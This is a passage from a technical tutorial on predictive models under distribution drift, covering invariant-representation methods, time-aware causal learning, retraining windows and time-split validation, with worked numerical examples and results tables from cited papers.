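A swap may join a stable part and a varying part that never occur together. For example, a young researcher with two co-authors might receive the varying part of a laboratory head with a hundred. Each link also belongs to two nodes, so replacing one researcher's pattern without changing those of the co-authors can produce a network that could not exist. Back-door adjustment has the same difficulty when it pairs readings from a heatwave with a snowstorm environment.

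Unrealistic combinations do limited harm if the varying part has no influence on the target, because the label is still correct after the swap and the model only learns to ignore something irrelevant. The harm is greater when the varying part does influence the target. For example, a researcher who changes fields meets new people and will probably publish with some of them. Keeping the old label after swapping the field gives the model a wrong example, and the penalty trains it to disregard a real cause. *CGRL* warns that forcing representations to be invariant across a whole graph can suppress useful local structure along with the noise.

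Generated samples don't remove this problem. They may fill gaps between the observed environments, but each method still pairs these samples with stable parts without checking whether the combination is plausible.

A yearly snapshot of a graph omits the order of events within the year. *Invariant Graph Representations for Continuous-Time Dynamic Graphs Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) argues that snapshot-based methods miss such detail, and that DIDA requires a lot of computation on continuous streams of events because it needs a set of substitutes for every snapshot.

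### How well the scores hold up

EAGLE's scores in the DyCIL paper differ slightly from the original ones, which suggests that the DyCIL team, a separate group, reran the method. On the missing fields, the AUC is 84.2 for COLLAB, compared with 84.4 originally, and 83.0 for ACT, compared with 82.7. With planted features, the scores differ by at most 0.3 points. This close agreement supports EAGLE's published accuracy on these datasets, but the rerun used the same data and kinds of shift, so it doesn't show that EAGLE works on other data or shifts.

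DIDA's scores are identical to the second decimal in the EAGLE, EvoGOOD and DyCIL papers. The later papers probably copied them, so the agreement isn't independent evidence of DIDA's performance. SILD's scores, by contrast, differ between two papers by 7.9 points at the strongest planted shift and by 2.5 points (84.1 and 81.7) on COLLAB's missing field. Most of the gains that EvoGOOD and DyCIL report over their best competitors are smaller than these differences, so a lead of a point or two could come from how a team set up its baselines.

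An analyst can check whether the swaps help by training the same network twice, once with $\lambda$ set to zero, and comparing the two on later snapshots. If the scores are about equal, the swaps aren't helping, though the network may still be worth using.

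## When the relation itself changes

The methods so far look for a relation that stays the same, or for the stable part of one. In some applications nothing stable predicts the target well. Suppose that a single input $X$ with variance 1 affects the target through a coefficient that grows by 0.1 in every period:

$$Y = b_t X + \text{noise}, \qquad b_t = 1 + 0.1t$$

The training data cover periods $t=0$ to 9, and the analyst needs a forecast at $t=15$. The table gives the excess squared error of four forecasts, which is the error beyond the unavoidable error from noise. It equals the squared difference between the coefficient each forecast uses and the true one.

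| Forecast | Coefficient used | Drift continues ($b=2.5$) | Drift stops at $t=9$ ($b=1.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore $X$ | 0 | 6.25 | 3.61 |
| Pooled fit (ERM) | 1.45 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Latest period's fit | 1.9 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Linear extrapolation | 2.5 | 0 | 0.36 |

Here $X$ is a direct cause of the target and no variable is missing, but given enough data, invariant causal prediction would reject every subset of inputs. Only a representation that discards $X$ would satisfy IRM's constraint, and that representation gives the worst forecast in both columns.

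Whether the latest fit or extrapolation predicts better depends on how fast the drift continues. If it continues at a fraction $s$ of its old pace, their errors are $0.36s^2$ and $0.36(1-s)^2$ respectively, so extrapolation is better when the drift keeps more than half its old pace. The training data are identical in both columns, so they can't show which will predict better. Every method below therefore either assumes something about how the relation changes or waits for new labels. Both approaches have drawbacks serious enough that the analyst should first rule out an unrecorded variable as the source of the apparent change.

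### Keeping the stable part and refitting the rest

Often only part of a relation changes. If the target also depends on a second input whose coefficient is constant, refitting everything on recent data wastes most of what the record contains about that input. Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, estimate the constant part from the whole record and only the changing part from recent data. They assume a linear model whose coefficients are the sum of two such parts:

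$$Y_t = X_t^\top \gamma_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \gamma_t = \beta^{\text{inv}} + \delta_t$$

A combination of inputs can have a constant effect even when no single input does. In one example, the coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_2$ change from (3.60, 0.23) to (1.87, 1.23). The combination $0.5X_1 + 0.87X_2$ keeps a coefficient of 2 throughout, while the coefficient of $0.87X_1 - 0.5X_2$ falls from 3 to 1. Invariant causal prediction cannot find the constant combination because it tests subsets of the original inputs.

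The method works as follows:

1. Divide the historical record into windows and estimate the covariances of the inputs in each.
2. Find combinations of the inputs that fall into blocks, with no correlation between blocks in any window. This is *joint block diagonalisation*.
3. Regress the target on the inputs in each window, average the coefficients, and take the part that belongs to each block. A block is stable if the forecast from its part is nearly uncorrelated with its own errors in the typical window.
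4. Fit $\beta^{\text{inv}}$ on the stable blocks, using the whole record.
5. Subtract this stable forecast from the target in a short, recent window of labelled data, and regress what is left on the other blocks. This gives $\delta_t$.

Step 2 matters because inputs can be correlated. If an input with a stable coefficient is correlated with one whose coefficient drifts, a regression on the first input alone attributes part of the second's effect to it, so the first input's estimated coefficient drifts too.

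Without recent labels, the analyst stops at step 4 and forecasts from $\beta^{\text{inv}}$ alone. Lazzaretto and colleagues prove that this is the best choice in the worst case if the changing coefficients can take any value in later periods. Any other guess about those coefficients could have the wrong sign.

With recent labels, the gain comes from having fewer coefficients to estimate from few cases. Let $p$ be the number of inputs, $n$ the length of the record, $m$ the length of the recent window and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. A regression fitted only to the recent window can't guarantee an expected error below $\sigma^2 p/m$. If the blocks are known, the decomposition has an error of roughly

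$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{d_{\text{inv}}}{n} + \frac{d_{\text{res}}}{m}\right)$$

where $d_{\text{inv}}$ and $d_{\text{res}}$ are the numbers of stable and changing dimensions. In one of their simulations there are ten inputs, seven stable dimensions, 6,000 historical cases and a noise variance of 0.64. With 30 recent cases, the two expressions come to 0.21 and 0.065. With 100, they are 0.064 and 0.020, so the ratio is the same but there is less error left to remove. The decomposition also works when the recent window has fewer cases than inputs, which makes an ordinary regression impossible.

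However, the method has to estimate the blocks, and this step is sensitive to noise. In the simulations, its advantage was clear for windows of 15 or 20 cases but had largely disappeared at 100. When Lazzaretto and colleagues supplied the true blocks, the decomposition did better at every window length. They regard estimating the stable and changing parts as the method's main limitation, and estimating them well requires a long record.

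They also tried the method on a physical device, a tunnel with a strong light at one end and an infrared sensor at the other. Two polarising filters stand between them, and the angle between the filters, which is not an input to the model, changes how much of the strong light reaches the sensor. Two small LEDs behind the filters affect the sensor the same way at every angle. The table gives the share of the sensor's variance that each forecast explains when no recent labels are available. The maximin forecast uses the coefficients that do best in the worst historical period.

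| Forecast | First 7,000 readings | Last 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.558 | −10.703 |
| Maximin | 0.477 | −2.194 |
| Stable part only | 0.019 | 0.062 |

A negative share means that a constant forecast would have been better. The least-squares forecast failed because it greatly overstated the effect of the strong light in the last readings. The stable part did not make the forecast worse, but it explained only 6% of the variance, because the sensor responds mostly to the light whose effect changes. Both LEDs should have been stable, but the method found only one stable dimension, probably because one LED happened to be weakly correlated (−0.11) with the strong light. Because so little was stable, refitting the rest on the last eight readings improved only slightly on an ordinary regression on the same eight.

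In the opening example, ignoring $X$ would beat the latest fit only if the coefficient fell below 0.95, half its last value. A change like this happened in the tunnel. An analyst who thinks another such change is unlikely should be reluctant to rely on the stable part alone.

The approach assumes that the same combinations remain stable, and uncorrelated with the rest, in later periods. It is also linear and treats observations at different times as independent, so a strongly autocorrelated series would need further work. But the changing coefficients can vary in any way over the historical record, as long as they are nearly constant within the recent window.

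### Modelling how the relation evolves

If no recent labels are available, a method can still try to forecast the relation. This task is usually called *evolving-domain generalisation*, where "domain" means environment. The model trains on a sequence of labelled periods and has to predict the target in the next few periods without their labels. Two earlier methods show the main options. LSSAE (2022) uses an autoencoder to infer hidden variables for each period and models how they develop. DRAIN (2023) generates the prediction network's weights for each new period, much as linear extrapolation generates the coefficient 2.5.

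Neither separates causes from coincidences, according to He, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains*. In their example, most traffic-camera images that contain a vehicle were taken by day, so a model can learn to detect daylight instead of vehicles. They found that LSSAE did this and proposed a method called SYNC to prevent it.

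SYNC assumes that hidden factors produce each image and its label. Some are static and some are dynamic, meaning that they change from period to period. Within each group, some factors cause the label and others are spurious. A further *drift factor* $Z^d$ changes how the causes act:

$$Y := f(Z_c^{\text{static}},\, Z_c^{\text{dynamic}},\, Z^d,\, \varepsilon)$$

In the opening example, $X$ would be a causal factor and $b_t$ the drift factor. Many recent methods have no equivalent of $b_t$. For example, *COGS* (Song, Cheng and colleagues) lets the dynamics of hidden variables differ between environments in a time series, but assumes that the causal variables have the same effect on the target in every environment.

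The training objective of SYNC has three terms:

$$\ell_{\text{pattern}} + \lambda_1\,\ell_{\text{overlap}} + \lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{cause}}$$

- $\ell_{\text{pattern}}$ trains a variational autoencoder to reconstruct the inputs and predict the labels. Recurrent networks learn to predict the dynamic factors and the drift factor from their earlier values.
- $\ell_{\text{overlap}}$ penalises information shared between the static and dynamic factors.
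- $\ell_{\text{cause}}$ selects the causal factors. It rewards static features that are alike for cases with the same label in successive periods, and dynamic features that agree with the static ones for cases with the same label in the same period. A learned mask keeps a fixed share of the features, 60% in the experiments.

When SYNC makes a forecast, it computes the static and dynamic factors from the new inputs. It carries the state of the dynamic factors forward from one period to the next, so unlabelled data keep them up to date. But it predicts the drift factor only from the pattern in training, so if the effect of the causes later stopped changing or changed direction, the predicted drift factor would not reflect this.

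### What the optimality claim covers

He and colleagues state that minimising this objective gives the *optimal causal predictor* for each period. They define this as a predictor whose causal factors carry as much information about the label as possible, and for which the spurious factors add nothing once the causal factors and the drift factor are known. The definition takes the period's drift factor as given, but SYNC has to forecast it for a later period, and the theorem doesn't cover the accuracy of that forecast.

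The proof also needs strong assumptions. The causal graph must be right, with no further hidden causes, and the causal factors must resemble one another more than they resemble the spurious ones. He et al. consider this last condition easy to meet, but it may be hard to meet in the traffic camera example. If most vehicles appear by day in every training period, images with vehicles resemble one another in their lighting as well as in containing a vehicle, so lighting could pass the test for a static causal factor. Invariant training has the same difficulty when the spurious correlation does not vary across its environments.

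One step in the theorem's argument is wrong as stated. He et al. infer that the static causal factors share more information with their own past than spurious factors do, because the causal factors are less uncertain once their past is known. But a factor that hardly varies within a class has little uncertainty to begin with, so knowing its past may barely reduce that uncertainty. The theorem is better read as a motivation for the objective than as a guarantee.

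### How much SYNC gains on real records

He et al. tested SYNC on seven datasets, each split in time order: the first half of the periods for training, the next sixth for choosing a model and the last third for testing. Circle and Sine are synthetic, and the third dataset contains handwritten digits rotated further in each period. The others are real records: yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, traffic camera images, an Italian company's electricity supply and the popularity of online news articles. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over the test periods. MMD-LSAE is a later version of LSSAE, and SDE-EDG represents change over time as a continuous random path.

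| Method | Circle | Sine | Rotated digits | Portraits | Traffic | Electricity | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.9 | 63.0 | 43.6 | 87.8 | 66.3 | 71.0 | 65.9 |
| IRM | 51.3 | 63.2 | 39.0 | 85.4 | 60.6 | 70.8 | 64.5 |
| DRAIN | 50.7 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 89.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 | 61.1 |
| LSSAE | 73.8 | 71.4 | 46.4 | 89.1 | 70.3 | 71.1 | 66.0 |
| MMD-LSAE | 79.5 | 71.4 | 49.2 | 90.4 | 69.6 | 71.4 | 66.4 |
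| SDE-EDG | 81.5 | 72.2 | 52.6 | 89.6 | 71.3 | 70.8 | 65.6 |
| SYNC | 84.7 | 76.1 | 50.8 | 90.8 | 72.2 | 71.7 | 65.6 |

SYNC beats ERM by an average of 9.2 points across all seven datasets, but by 2.3 points across the four real ones. It is slightly worse than ERM on the news data, and it leads the best competitor by less than a point on the other three real datasets. IRM does worse than ERM on five of the seven datasets, including all four real ones.

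Averaged over the datasets, SYNC's accuracy in the worst test period was 63.4%, compared with 58.1% for the next best method. This lead also comes almost entirely from the artificial datasets; on the real records it is between 0.1 and 1.3 points. Modelling change had not helped the earlier methods much on this measure. Seven of them scored between 51.2% and 58.1%, while iDAG, a causal method that ignores time, scored 56.1%. He and colleagues suggest that a method that has learned the wrong pattern of change gets worse the further ahead it predicts. SDE-EDG's results on Circle fit this explanation. Its accuracy was at least 93%, and no lower than SYNC's, in each of the first six test periods, but fell to 45% in the ninth.

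It isn't clear how much the drift factor contributes. He and colleagues removed other parts of the method in turn on the rotated digits, where the two causal losses together raised average accuracy from 45.7% to 50.8%. They did not remove the drift factor, and rotation changes how a digit looks rather than which digit it is. Their most direct test of a changing relation uses three variants of Circle in which the boundary between the two classes moves:

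| Movement of the boundary | LSSAE | MMD-LSAE | SYNC | SYNC, worst period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 53.1 | 65.5 | 67.2 | 49.0 |
| Abrupt | 57.8 | 68.7 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| Irregular | 53.8 | 53.8 | 77.0 | 69.0 |

SYNC had its largest lead when the boundary moved irregularly, with no trend to learn. When the boundary moved gradually, the case best suited to a model of evolution, SYNC's accuracy in the worst period was about chance. Its advantage may therefore come more from better features than from predicting how the boundary will move.

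The comparison with 20 other methods also omits a simple one, an ordinary model trained only on the latest periods. In the opening example, such a model has a third of the pooled fit's error if the drift continues and no error if it stops.

### Learning from simulated drift

A method can learn patterns of change from many simulated records instead of one short record. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) does this for tabular data. It uses a *prior-data fitted network*, a neural network trained on many simulated datasets to predict the hidden labels in each. After training, the network's weights stay fixed. An analyst gives it a whole labelled training set together with the new cases, and it returns predictions in a single pass.

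Helli and colleagues generate the simulated datasets with structural causal models, and they make the data drift by adding a secondary causal model whose outputs change the parameters of the primary one over time. The network therefore trains on datasets in which the relation between inputs and target changes, and it has to infer from the labelled periods how the later ones will differ. The trained network runs in seconds on small and medium-sized datasets and needs no tuning. Helli and colleagues say that no earlier method for tabular data had consistently beaten ordinary supervised learning, which ignores such shifts.

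The opening example shows what such a network would ideally learn. Suppose that among the simulated records that look like the ten observed periods, the drift continues in half and stops in the other half. The forecast with the lowest average error then uses a coefficient of 2.2, halfway between the latest fit of 1.9 and the extrapolated value of 2.5. Its excess error is 0.09 whether the drift continues or stops, while the other two coefficients each average 0.18. If the drift continued in 80% of the simulations, the best coefficient would be 2.38, with an excess error of 0.01 if the drift continues and 0.23 if it stops.

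This replaces a single assumed trend with a range of possible ones, but the simulations still determine the weight of each. An analyst can't easily check whether those weights suit a particular hospital or market, because they are spread through the network's parameters. The method is convenient enough to try on any small table with a time column, alongside a model fitted to recent data.

### Updating the model with new labels

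The most direct response to a changing relation is to retrain the model. The analyst needs recent labels and has to decide how much old data to keep, but doesn't need a theory of how the relation changes.

Suppose the analyst fits the opening example on the last $k$ periods, with $n$ cases in each, to forecast the next period. If the noise has variance 1 and $X$ is either +1 or −1, the expected excess error is

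$$\left(\frac{0.1\,(k+1)}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{kn}$$

The first term comes from using outdated cases and grows with the window. The second is sampling error and shrinks with it.

| Cases per period | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.123 | 0.107 | 0.130 | 0.323 |
| 20 | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.057 | 0.100 | 0.308 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.043 | 0.092 | 0.304 |

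With 100 cases per period, using the latest period alone works best. With five cases per period, using three periods is better. Using the whole record is the worst choice in every row, even though it has the most data. Shorter windows work better when drift is faster, and longer ones work better when labels are noisier.

**Recency weighting** replaces the window's abrupt cutoff with weights that decline with age. If each period counts half as much as the one after it, the fitted coefficient at the end of the record is 1.80. A window of three periods gives the same coefficient and about the same sampling error. Weights are often more convenient than a window because the influence of an unusual period fades instead of vanishing all at once.

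**Fine-tuning** briefly continues training the old model on new cases. In the example, each gradient step moves the coefficient part of the way from its old value to the value that fits the new data. Moving it halfway after every period gives almost the same coefficient as using weights that halve with each period of age. The number and size of the steps therefore act like a choice of window, though only loosely for a large network. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than full retraining, but a network can lose accuracy on older conditions that later return, such as last winter's. *Continual learning* is the study of how to update a model without this loss.

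All these methods are only as current as their latest labels. If labels arrive $d$ periods late, the latest fit is $d+1$ periods old when the model makes its forecast, and the drift alone adds an excess error of $0.01(d+1)^2$. This is 0.01 with no delay and 0.36 with a delay of five periods. A shop learns its sales within a day, but a lender may wait years to find out who repays. Labels can also be scarce for other reasons, such as when a doctor has to examine each case.

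An update adapts the model to the last change, which may not resemble the next, as Google found with its refitted flu model.

### Holding on to stability or tracking the change

Invariance has the advantage of needing neither labels from the later period nor a guess about the trend. It can protect against a change that has no precedent in the record, as the stable part did in the light tunnel. But it loses whatever the discarded inputs would have contributed, which was nearly everything in the tunnel and all of the predictable variation in the opening example.

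Tracking keeps those inputs, so it is the better choice when they matter a great deal and their effect changes slowly relative to how fast labels arrive. But it can fail worse than an invariant model, because it keeps using an outdated relation until enough new labels arrive to correct it. If the coefficient in the opening example suddenly became −1, the excess error would be 8.41 for the latest fit and 12.25 for extrapolation, but only 1 for a forecast that ignores $X$.

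A plot of the relation over time helps with the choice. The analyst fits the same regression separately in each period and plots the coefficients with their standard errors:

- If some coefficients, or combinations of them, stay level while others move, the analyst can keep the level ones and refit the rest on recent data.
- If a coefficient jumps at a known event and is level afterwards, data from before the event should get little or no weight, and there is no trend to extrapolate.
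- If a coefficient moves steadily in one direction, extrapolation deserves a trial. With 20 cases per period and noise of variance 1, the slope of 0.1 in the example has a standard error of about 0.025, so ten periods are enough to establish it. With five cases per period the standard error is 0.05, and the evidence is marginal.
- If a coefficient changes sign or size without any pattern, recent labels soon go out of date. A stable part is then the safest basis for a forecast, provided it explains enough to be useful.

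Extrapolation also becomes riskier the further ahead the model has to predict. If the drift has stopped, extrapolating one period ahead increases the loss by only 0.01 in the example, but extrapolating six periods ahead increases it by 0.36. The sampling error of the extrapolated coefficient is also about three times as large at six periods as at one. A known mechanism can justify a longer extrapolation. For example, a sensor may well keep wearing at its present rate, while a change in customers' habits may end when everyone has adopted the new product.

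The analyst can also pretend that the record ended earlier. With data only up to $t=3$, the excess error at $t=9$ is 0.56 for the pooled fit, 0.36 for the latest fit and 0 for extrapolation. This supports extrapolating six periods ahead, but the result would be the same whether or not the drift stopped at $t=9$.

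## Testing a method on later data

To test a method fairly, the analyst chooses a cut-off date, builds the model from information available by then, and scores it on later data. Most mistakes in such tests involve using information from after the cut-off in training or tuning, which makes the method look more accurate than it will be in use.

### Splitting by time

In a *time split*, all test data are later than all training data. Whether it is appropriate depends on the application. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets, gives the example of two people who use the same transaction records. One looks for fraud among past transactions. Her unlabelled cases come from the same period as her labelled ones, so a random split is appropriate. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens. He needs a time split, because a random split would overstate the accuracy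 of any model that exploits later information.

The overstatement can be large. *Aeolus* (2025), a dataset of flight delays, includes a comparison of seven models under both splits. The random split raised the AUC (0.5 for guessing) by 0.057 on average. For a simple neural network, the AUC rose from 0.600 to 0.645, but accuracy hardly changed (68.9% and 68.8%), so an analyst who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

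Random splits are common partly because many datasets have no timestamps. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 tabular datasets from earlier benchmarks. They judged that 53 might contain drift, but only 15 had the timestamps that a time split requires. They then assembled eight industrial datasets with timestamps and used them to compare time splits with random splits. For each dataset, they made three time splits by sliding a window along it, and three random splits of the same sizes. On each split, they trained four kinds of model with 15 random seeds.

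Scores were generally worse on the time splits and varied more between seeds. The ranking of the models also changed. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, lost part of its lead over neural networks on six of the eight datasets. TabR, which looks up similar training cases, did better relative to the other models on random splits than on time splits. The changes in ranking are stronger evidence than the drop in scores, because the last period may be harder to predict for every model.

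The cut-off applies to everything computed from the data, including the averages used to scale the inputs. For example, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, gave their flight-delay models each airline's past delay rate, computed only from training-period flights on earlier days.

### Leaving a gap for late labels

If labels arrive late, the model can't train on the newest inputs before the cut-off because they have no labels yet. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model for homelessness services in which each label covers 12 months. A model built on 1 January 2019 can use outcomes from 2018 at the latest, so its newest training inputs date from before 1 January 2018. To use more of the record, the study adds earlier 12-month windows at three-month intervals, back to January 2013.

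The test should leave the same gap between the training labels and the test data as there will be in use. Without it, the model would train on more recent labels than it will have in practice, and the test would underestimate the error from drift.

Late labels can also distort the test set. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) uses only trials that have ended. Splitting them by start date would have put too many short trials in the later sets, because long trials that started at the same time were still running. The paper sorts the trials by completion date instead, which made the sets more alike.

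Splitting trials by end date is a problem if the forecast is needed when a trial starts, because the training set may include outcomes that weren't known then. For example, a trial that ran from 2016 to 2021 could be in the test set while one that ended in 2020 is in the training set. It would be cleaner to split by start date and end the test period early enough for nearly all its trials to have finished.

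### Rolling the test forward

Testing a method with several cut-off dates shows whether its advantage recurs, which a single date can't show because it tests the method only on whatever changed next. *Beyond IID* sets the length of the test period to suit the application and moves the cut-off back step by step, training each time on all the data before it. It doesn't use cut-offs that leave less than half of the data for training, because such a test would be too unlike the real application.

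*Drift Happens* (2026) tests models on every later slice of the record, which shows how accuracy falls as a model ages. It also holds out 30% of each past slice as a reference. Without this reference, an analyst could mistake a difficult task for drift. For example, a model that is 70% accurate on later data has hardly decayed if it is 71% accurate on held-out past data.

The test should also update the model on the schedule planned for its use. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón, 2026) compares XGBoost with SARIMA, a classical seasonal time-series model, and with *persistence*, which forecasts that the latest value will continue. The data were 2,350 daily measurements of particulate pollution from one station. With one fixed split between training and test data, XGBoost appeared to do well from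 one to seven days ahead. When the split moved forward every month and the models were updated each time, XGBoost no longer consistently beat persistence at short and intermediate ranges, while SARIMA consistently beat it at every range. Data from one station can't establish how often such reversals occur, but they show that a single split can favour the wrong model.

### Where validation data come from

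Every method has settings to choose, such as the weight $\lambda$ on an invariance penalty, the number of environments or when to stop training. The analyst chooses them by comparing scores on validation data, which can come from three places:

- **A random sample of the training period.** This leaves recent data in the training set, but it favours features that fit the past. A spurious feature still works in such a sample, so a penalty that removes it looks harmful.
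- **The latest part of the training period.** This is usually more like the future, but the model then can't train on the most recent data. It also rewards stability only if a relevant change has already happened by then.
- **The test period.** This gives the best scores, but it leaks the answer even if no test case enters the training set.

Results on Colored MNIST show how much this choice can matter. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) trained ERM and IRM on it and chose the settings in three ways. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over test environments.

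| Validation data | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM has a large lead only if its settings are chosen using data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

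### Random or latest-period validation

The usual advice for data collected over time is to validate on the latest period before the cut-off. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) trained 11 kinds of model on the eight TabReD datasets and always tested them on later data. Validating on a random sample of the data before the cut-off, instead of on the latest period, improved test scores by 2.17% on average.

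Cai and Ye then looked for the reason by changing one thing at a time, using three of the models:

1. They kept the validation and test sets the same and trained on data closer to the test period. This improved scores by 1.62%.
2. They kept the training and test sets the same and moved the validation set, so that its distance in time from the training data was more like that of the test set. This improved scores by 0.59%.
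3. They took the validation set from before the training data instead of after it. This lowered scores by 0.91%, less than the gain from training on recent data.

They therefore propose training on the data up to the cut-off and validating on the earliest data. This improved scores by 2.18%, about as much as random validation did, and the scores varied less. Relative to latest-period validation, the standard deviation of the scores rose by 17% on average with their split and by 154% with random validation. Part of this difference arises because the random figure includes variation between three different samples as well as between seeds.

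The gains also vary widely between datasets. Nearly all of the 1.62% average gain from more recent training data comes from two datasets, one of house prices and one of shop offers, which Cai and Ye identify as the most unevenly sampled over time. Across the other six, the average gain is about 0.03%, and all three models did slightly worse on the weather data. More recent data can therefore help a lot, but an analyst should check whether it does for their own dataset.

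Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko reached a different conclusion with much larger datasets. They trained on up to about ten million cases and compared validation on a random sample of the training period with validation on a later period. Up to roughly a million training cases, the choice of validation set usually made little difference to accuracy on later data. Beyond that, neural networks tuned on the random sample could get worse on later data as the training set grew, even while they improved on held-out data from the training period. This decline was clearest for weather, flight delays and cooking times, and validation on a later period mostly prevented it. LightGBM, a method similar to XGBoost, was less sensitive to the choice of validation set.

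One reason may be the size of the network. On data from the training period, larger networks did better, and their advantage grew with more training data. On later data, about 100,000 parameters were enough for most datasets.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko used the same training set with both kinds of validation, so they measured only the effect on the choice of settings. In Cai and Ye's main comparison, random validation also let the model train on more recent data, which accounted for most of the gain. A sensible compromise is to choose the settings on the latest period and then retrain with them on all data up to the cut-off, though neither study tests this directly. When there is time to try both kinds of validation, it is useful to report both, as *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) does.

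Retraining doesn't solve the problem for every model. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which take the labelled data as context, normally have no separate validation step. On three datasets with a deliberately widened shift, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko added the later validation cases to TabPFN's context. This improved its forecasts, but they still got worse as the number of older cases grew.

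### The lesson of DomainBed

A fair comparison also gives every method the same amount of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed benchmark for this purpose, with nine algorithms and seven image datasets. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and test environment, and repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total.

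When settings were chosen on the training environments, average accuracy was 67.0% for ERM, 66.0% for IRM and 65.5% for group DRO. CORAL, which trains features to have similar means and covariances in every environment, was the most accurate method at 67.2%. No method beat ERM by more than one percentage point under any of the three ways of choosing settings. ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz checked, probably because they used a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning. Much of the improvement reported in earlier work may therefore have been over weak baselines.

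DomainBed's environments are things like drawing styles and camera locations, so its results provide little evidence about drift over time. The lesson about baselines has held up fairly well, though. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a study in which ERM++, a more thoroughly tuned version of ERM, outperformed all recent specialised methods on DomainBed. The same paper proves that pooled ERM is not the best choice when the relation between inputs and target differs between environments and the environment of each new case is known. Training that uses this information does better. In the flu example, using the season as an input gave the same advantage.

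Extra tuning doesn't guarantee a gain on other data either. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared runs across the whole range of settings instead of only the best ones. ERM++ beat plain ERM in 52.9% of these comparisons, and the average difference was zero.

The most recent evidence on whether any method beats ERM is mixed. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine signals such as video and sound. They describe the gains over ERM as marginal. That description fits sentiment analysis, where the best method was 66.6% accurate and ERM 65.6%. But the best method led by 4 to 6 points on a set of kitchen videos, and by 8 points (78.2% against 69.9%) in diagnosing motor faults.

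These leads are somewhat inflated because they belong to whichever method scored highest on the test. MBCD was one of the strongest methods on the kitchen videos but came last on the motors, so an analyst who chose it for the motors because of its video results would have done better with ERM.

A method's published lead over another can also shrink when someone reruns both. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists results on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations. The published accuracies were 56.4% for IB-ERM, which adds an information-bottleneck penalty to ERM, and 46.1% for ERM. In the paper's own runs, they were 50.3% and 49.0%. The published figures may come from different set-ups, which is a good reason not to compare them directly.

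### Baselines that a claim must beat

A claim that a method handles drift should include comparisons with simple alternatives, tested at the same cut-off dates:

- **Tuned ERM**, with the same network, inputs and validation data, and as many settings tried.
- **ERM on recent data only.** The analyst chooses the length of the window on validation data. If this does as well, the older environments may be adding nothing.
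- **Input normalisation**, which accounted for most of FOIL's gain, for any series whose level drifts.
- **Periodic retraining**, as often as new labels arrive. A method that never needs new labels may still be worth using if it comes close to this.
- **The calendar as an input.** Cai and Ye added smooth yearly, monthly, weekly and daily cycles to three models, which improved scores by 0.54% on average. Splitting the timestamp into year, month, day and so on made them 0.39% worse, so the form of the input matters.
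- **Persistence**, for forecasts of a series from its own past.

These baselines should include any useful component of the new method that is unrelated to environments. For example, if the new method uses a better network or normalises its inputs, ERM should too.

### Checks on inferred environments

A method can beat all these baselines without its environments being the reason. Four further checks can show whether they matter:

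1. **Shuffle the inferred labels.** Freeze the labels, reassign them at random while keeping the groups the same size, and retrain. If accuracy doesn't fall, the particular grouping isn't what helps. When environments last for weeks or months, it is better to shift the whole sequence of labels along the record, because this keeps the length of each spell.
2. **Set the number of environments to one.** Keep the network, loss and tuning the same, as in FOIL's ablation.
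3. **Compare the groups with recorded seasons or events.** The analyst should also train the same method on the recorded groups. If these work as well, there is no need to infer anything. A mismatch isn't proof of failure, since recorded labels can be too coarse, but it does call for an explanation.
4. **Vary the seed.** Compare the groups from different runs as well as the accuracy, allowing for the fact that group 1 in one run may be group 2 in another. If the groups differ each time while accuracy stays the same, they are unlikely to represent real conditions.

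Shuffling the environment labels needs care when a method alternates between inferring environments and training its predictor. If the method can revise the labels after the shuffle, it may recover the original ones.

### A gain that disappears

In this invented example, a shop forecasts its weekly sales with a new method that normalises the inputs, infers two environments and penalises differences between them. The table gives the mean squared error for each of five random seeds, averaged over four cut-off dates.

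| Seed | ERM | ERM, normalised inputs | New method | New method, labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

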